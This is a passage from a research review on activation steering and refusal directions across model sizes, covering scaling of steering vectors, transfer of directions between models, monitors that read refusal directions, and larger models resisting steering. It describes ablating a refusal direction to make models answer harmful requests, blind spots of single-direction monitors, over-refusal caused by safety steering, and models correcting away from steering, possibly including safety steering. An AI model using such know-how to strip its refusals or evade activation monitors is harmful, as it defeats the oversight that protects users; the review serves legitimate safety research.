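The 7B model did significantly better in 8 of the 16 combinations and the 32B model in 2, while the other 6 were inconclusive. The smaller model also showed the intended behaviours more strongly on average, so its advantage wasn't only that its answers were more coherent or varied. Still, none of the behaviours was refusal, and two models are too few to establish a trend. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to OLMo.

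They also used the same range of strengths, 0.1 to 1.0, for both models, which may have been too weak for the larger one. When they steered towards hallucination with CAA vectors of length 1, the correlation between strength and coherence was −0.46 in the 7B model and −0.18 in the 32B model. Steering that has little effect on a model's coherence may also have little effect on its behaviour.

### What counts as steerable in Pythia

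Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied pairs of concepts such as Europe and Asia or hot and cold. Billa tested whether each concept is easy to read from a model's activations using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer to show which token would rank first. Billa counts a concept as steerable if the right token ranks first on more than 10% of the prompts at some layer.

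The rise from 5 to 9 concepts is therefore a rise in how many the logit lens can read. Billa measured the steering itself separately, by adding a difference-in-means vector and recording how much the probability of the target word rose:

| Pythia model | Concepts above the threshold | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 of 23 | 1.1 points |
| 410M | 6 of 23 | 3.8 points |
| 1B | 7 of 23 | 2.2 points |
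| 2.8B | 9 of 23 | 3.0 points |
| 6.9B | 9 of 23 | 3.7 points |

The average steering effect more than tripled from the smallest model to the largest, but it had already reached the largest model's level at 410M. The number of steerable concepts may have risen partly because larger models know more answers. When Gemma 2 2B answered wrongly, the logit lens seldom showed the right token early.

Readability predicted which concepts Billa could steer, and did so better in larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.42 in the 160M model and 0.86 in the 6.9B model. But a readable concept was not always steerable. In Gemma 2 2B, the logit lens read "even" or "odd" correctly on 27% of prompts, yet steering changed the probability of the target word by less than one percentage point. The vector separated even numbers from odd ones but did not point towards the word "odd" in the model's output.

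### Did every model get the same push?

Adding a vector of length 10 changes an activation of length 50 by 20%, but an activation of length 200 by only 5%. Activations vary in length between layers and between models, so *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that the same strength can be negligible in one layer or model and overwhelming in another. The strength needed can differ greatly even between models of similar size. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), steering verb tense and aspect required strengths of 5 to 25 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 100 to 250 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper links this difference to Qwen's longer activations.

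Researchers can correct for length by setting the strength as a fraction c of the activation's own length, written ‖x‖:

x′ = x + c‖x‖ r̂

With c = 0.1, the added vector in every model is a tenth as long as the activation. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a similar ratio alongside the raw strength so readers can compare results across layers and model families.

None of the three size comparisons scaled its vectors this way. Ali and colleagues scaled theirs to the average length of the differences between refusing and complying activations. This is reasonable because it moves an activation about as far as the typical gap between the two kinds of answer, but that gap may be a different fraction of the activation's length in each model. Deshpande and colleagues used one range of strengths for both models, and Billa added each difference vector without scaling it to the activation.

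Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show that these choices can make steering appear to depend on model size. They steered Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. When they used unscaled vectors, steered at a fixed layer and measured the probability of the first token, steering seemed to improve steadily with model size. But the length of the vectors varied between 12% and 27% of the activations' length, with no clear relation to model size.

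The researchers then scaled the vectors to the activations, used some of the 24 concepts to choose a layer and strength for each model, and tested on the rest. They also used a stricter measure that compared the target with a control concept. With these changes, steering worked at every size, and the trend was no longer significant. The estimated effect rose by 0.31 with each doubling of size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. These results are compatible with no trend or a moderate rise, and do not suggest a steep decline.

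A poor choice of layer and strength can also make steering appear to work less well as models grow. At one hand-picked setting, the share of concepts that passed the researchers' tests was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, from the smallest model to the largest. When the researchers chose the setting separately for each model, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%.

Ali and colleagues tried every layer, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain the decline in Llama 2. A badly chosen steering strength still could, because they did not look for the best strength in each model. But Wu and colleagues did not repeat the refusal experiment, and their main comparison used base models without chat training. Someone would have to rerun the Llama 2 test at several scaled strengths to find out whether the decline is real.

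### Readable concepts and resistant models

All three results could be true at once. Steering with a simple vector works only when the model represents the concept in a form the vector can use. Larger models may do this for more concepts, but steering may change their behavior less for each one. Suppose steering works for 20% of concepts in a small model and shifts behavior by 30 percentage points for each, while in a larger model it works for 40% and shifts behavior by 15 points for each. The average shift over all concepts is 6 points in both models.

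The Pythia results don't show models becoming steadily more resistant to steering as they grow. If only the readable concepts contributed to the average effect, each would have moved by about 15 points in the 410M model, 7 in the 1B model and 9 in the 6.9B model.

Refusal already seems to meet the first condition in small chat models. Llama 3.2 1B separates harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. In a small test on that model, Billa found that steering away from refusal had more effect at layers with clearer separation. So the growing number of readable concepts in Pythia is no reason to expect refusal to become easier to steer. But meeting the condition isn't enough, because ablating such a vector in the informal project left most of the Llama model's refusals in place.

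McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, provide the most direct evidence that a larger model can resist steering. They asked models to explain ordinary subjects, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards something unrelated, such as body positions. Sometimes a model drifted off topic, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question while still being steered. Llama 3.3 70B did this and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses. The rate was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and in Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B.

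McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each feature to make a model's first attempt score about 30 out of 100, so weaker steering probably doesn't explain the higher rate in the 70B model. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained such a restart. But the researchers can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. Gemma 2 27B stayed below 1% despite being more than three times the size of Llama 3.1 8B, so resistance doesn't simply grow with size. The researchers also counted only corrections that the model stated, and may have missed unstated ones.

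This kind of recovery can't explain the decline in Llama 2, because a model that only has to choose between two answers doesn't generate a longer response in which it could correct a mistake. If the larger Llama 2 models do resist steering, they must do so while computing the choice. Evidence cited in other papers is also mixed on whether larger models are easier to steer. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that newer and larger models can be more steerable under some interventions, while *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites evidence that larger models are not necessarily more steerable.

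### Moving a direction from a small model to a large one

Researchers usually can't copy a vector from a small model into a larger one, because the two residual streams have different numbers of dimensions. Even when the numbers match, the same dimension may represent something different in each model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped vectors directly, but only between versions of a model with the same width and depth, such as Qwen 2.5 7B and its chat and mathematics versions.

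To cross sizes, researchers run the same text through both models and fit a map from one set of activations to the other. If s is an activation in the small model and t is the matching one in the large model, the map has the form

t ≈ Ws + k

where W is a matrix and k is a constant vector. A refusal direction is the difference between two average activations, so the constant cancels. If r is the direction in the small model, the mapped direction is Wr. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes finding steering vectors in a small model and moving them to a larger one in this way, although its formula adds the constant back.

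*VERS* (2026) tested steering in much larger models than the refusal studies have, but it studied doubt rather than refusal. It found a direction in Qwen3 1.7B that reduces the doubts the model writes in its reasoning, and mapped it into larger Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. Steering with this direction shortened the reasoning and reduced the number of doubtful paragraphs at every size tested, although the researchers had to tune the strength for each model.

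Reading the larger models worked less well than steering them. The same researchers had trained a tool on the 1.7B model that describes an activation in words and then rebuilds the activation from the description. The rebuilt activations captured 63% of the variation in the 1.7B model, but only 33% to 39% when the researchers used maps to apply the tool to larger models. A direction can therefore still steer a larger model when a tool for reading activations has lost much of its accuracy, so a small model's monitor may not transfer as well as its steering directions.

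The evidence that the refusal direction itself transfers between models comes from models with different architectures. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used harmful and harmless prompts to fit maps between models, then ablated the mapped refusal direction. This made every non-transformer architecture tested answer harmful requests more often, while a random direction sent through the same map had much less effect.

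A map fitted on those prompts could succeed even if the models share no deeper structure. Fitting it matches the small model's harmful and harmless averages to the large model's, so the difference between the small model's averages also gets mapped to the large model's refusal direction. The paper tries to rule this out by allowing only rotations, which can't stretch or reshape the space. But a rotation can turn any one direction into any other, so fitting the map on text unrelated to harm would be a stronger test.

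Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, used general instructions to fit maps between the activations of different models. They used seven chat models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that each layer in one model corresponds to a band of neighbouring layers in another. For maps from smaller to larger models, the mapped activations scored 0.81 on one measure of how well they matched the real ones, compared with 0.69 when the researchers paired layers by relative depth. The middle layer of a small model therefore isn't necessarily the right counterpart of the middle layer of a large one. The maps also transferred a steering intervention and a hallucination detector better than the alternatives did, but the researchers didn't test models above 8 billion parameters.

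### What a monitor might miss

A monitor could measure a model's activations along its refusal direction and raise an alarm when the value is high. The studies above did not test such a monitor across model sizes, so its likely weaknesses are inferred from steering experiments.

A monitor that reads one direction can still work when several directions control refusal. If every harmful request produces a signal along two directions, reading either one is enough. The monitor fails when some harmful requests produce a signal only along the direction it doesn't read. For example, if requests about weapons lie at (4, 0) and requests about fraud at (0, 4), a monitor that reads only the first direction detects the weapons requests but gives the fraud requests a score of zero. The monitor may also miss refusals unrelated to harm, since Wang and colleagues could not control instructed refusal with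 the safety directions.

A more basic problem with using the refusal signal to detect harmful requests is that successfully tricking a model into answering one lowers the signal. Zhao and colleagues found that a separate harmfulness signal often remains in such cases, so it is a better signal to monitor. A developer would need to check that the two signals are also separate in models larger than those in the study.

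Combining classifiers from several layers can improve detection. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained hallucination detectors on question-answering data in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on more general data. A logistic classifier, which reads one direction at one layer, was right 71% of the time. Combining such classifiers from every layer raised this to 82%, but on another set of prompts, the best single layer did about as well as the combination. Beaglehole and colleagues also detected harmful and toxic content in models with 8, 9 and 70 billion parameters, but they trained separate detectors for each model and did not transfer one from a small model to a large one.

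### Steering a larger model towards safety

Developers might instead add the refusal direction to make a model safer. The main drawback is over-refusal, because adding the direction strongly enough makes a model refuse harmless requests too. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports a direction that made one model refuse more jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past its safety training. The researchers tried to repeat the result in four other models, tuning the strength for each because the vectors differed in length. They describe the results as partial replications. When they also added the direction on benign prompts, the rate of false refusals varied between models.

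Developers would still need this test if they scaled the steering strength to the size of the activations. Suppose a small model refuses most jailbreaks at a strength of 20 and starts to refuse harmless requests at 40, while a larger model reaches those two thresholds at 60 and 65. Tripling the strength to 60 would work for the larger model, but it would leave a margin of only 5 before the model starts to refuse harmless requests, compared with 20 in the small model. Developers would have to measure both thresholds in the larger model to discover this.

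Studies of steering should also compare it with simpler methods. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) evaluated 23 methods on two models and found that no activation steering method balanced effectiveness and side effects better than a prompt did. Steering could still produce stronger effects, but with more side effects. Methods that learned the intervention generally did better than those that didn't.

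A small model can still save developers time in choosing which concepts to test in a larger one. Billa found that the concepts readable with the logit lens in Qwen 1.5B were largely the ones that responded to steering in Llama 8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85. But developers need to test the direction, layer and strength again in the larger model. Those tests should include long written answers, because a vector that changes a model's first words may not steer the whole response.

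Resistance to steering could make the larger model harder to protect as well as harder to attack. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model can't distinguish harmful steering from helpful steering, so it might also correct itself away from safety steering. They tested only irrelevant topics, not safety steering. When they told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of responses in which it restarted its answer rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. A safety vector might therefore work less well with a system prompt that includes such an instruction to self-correct than with no system prompt.
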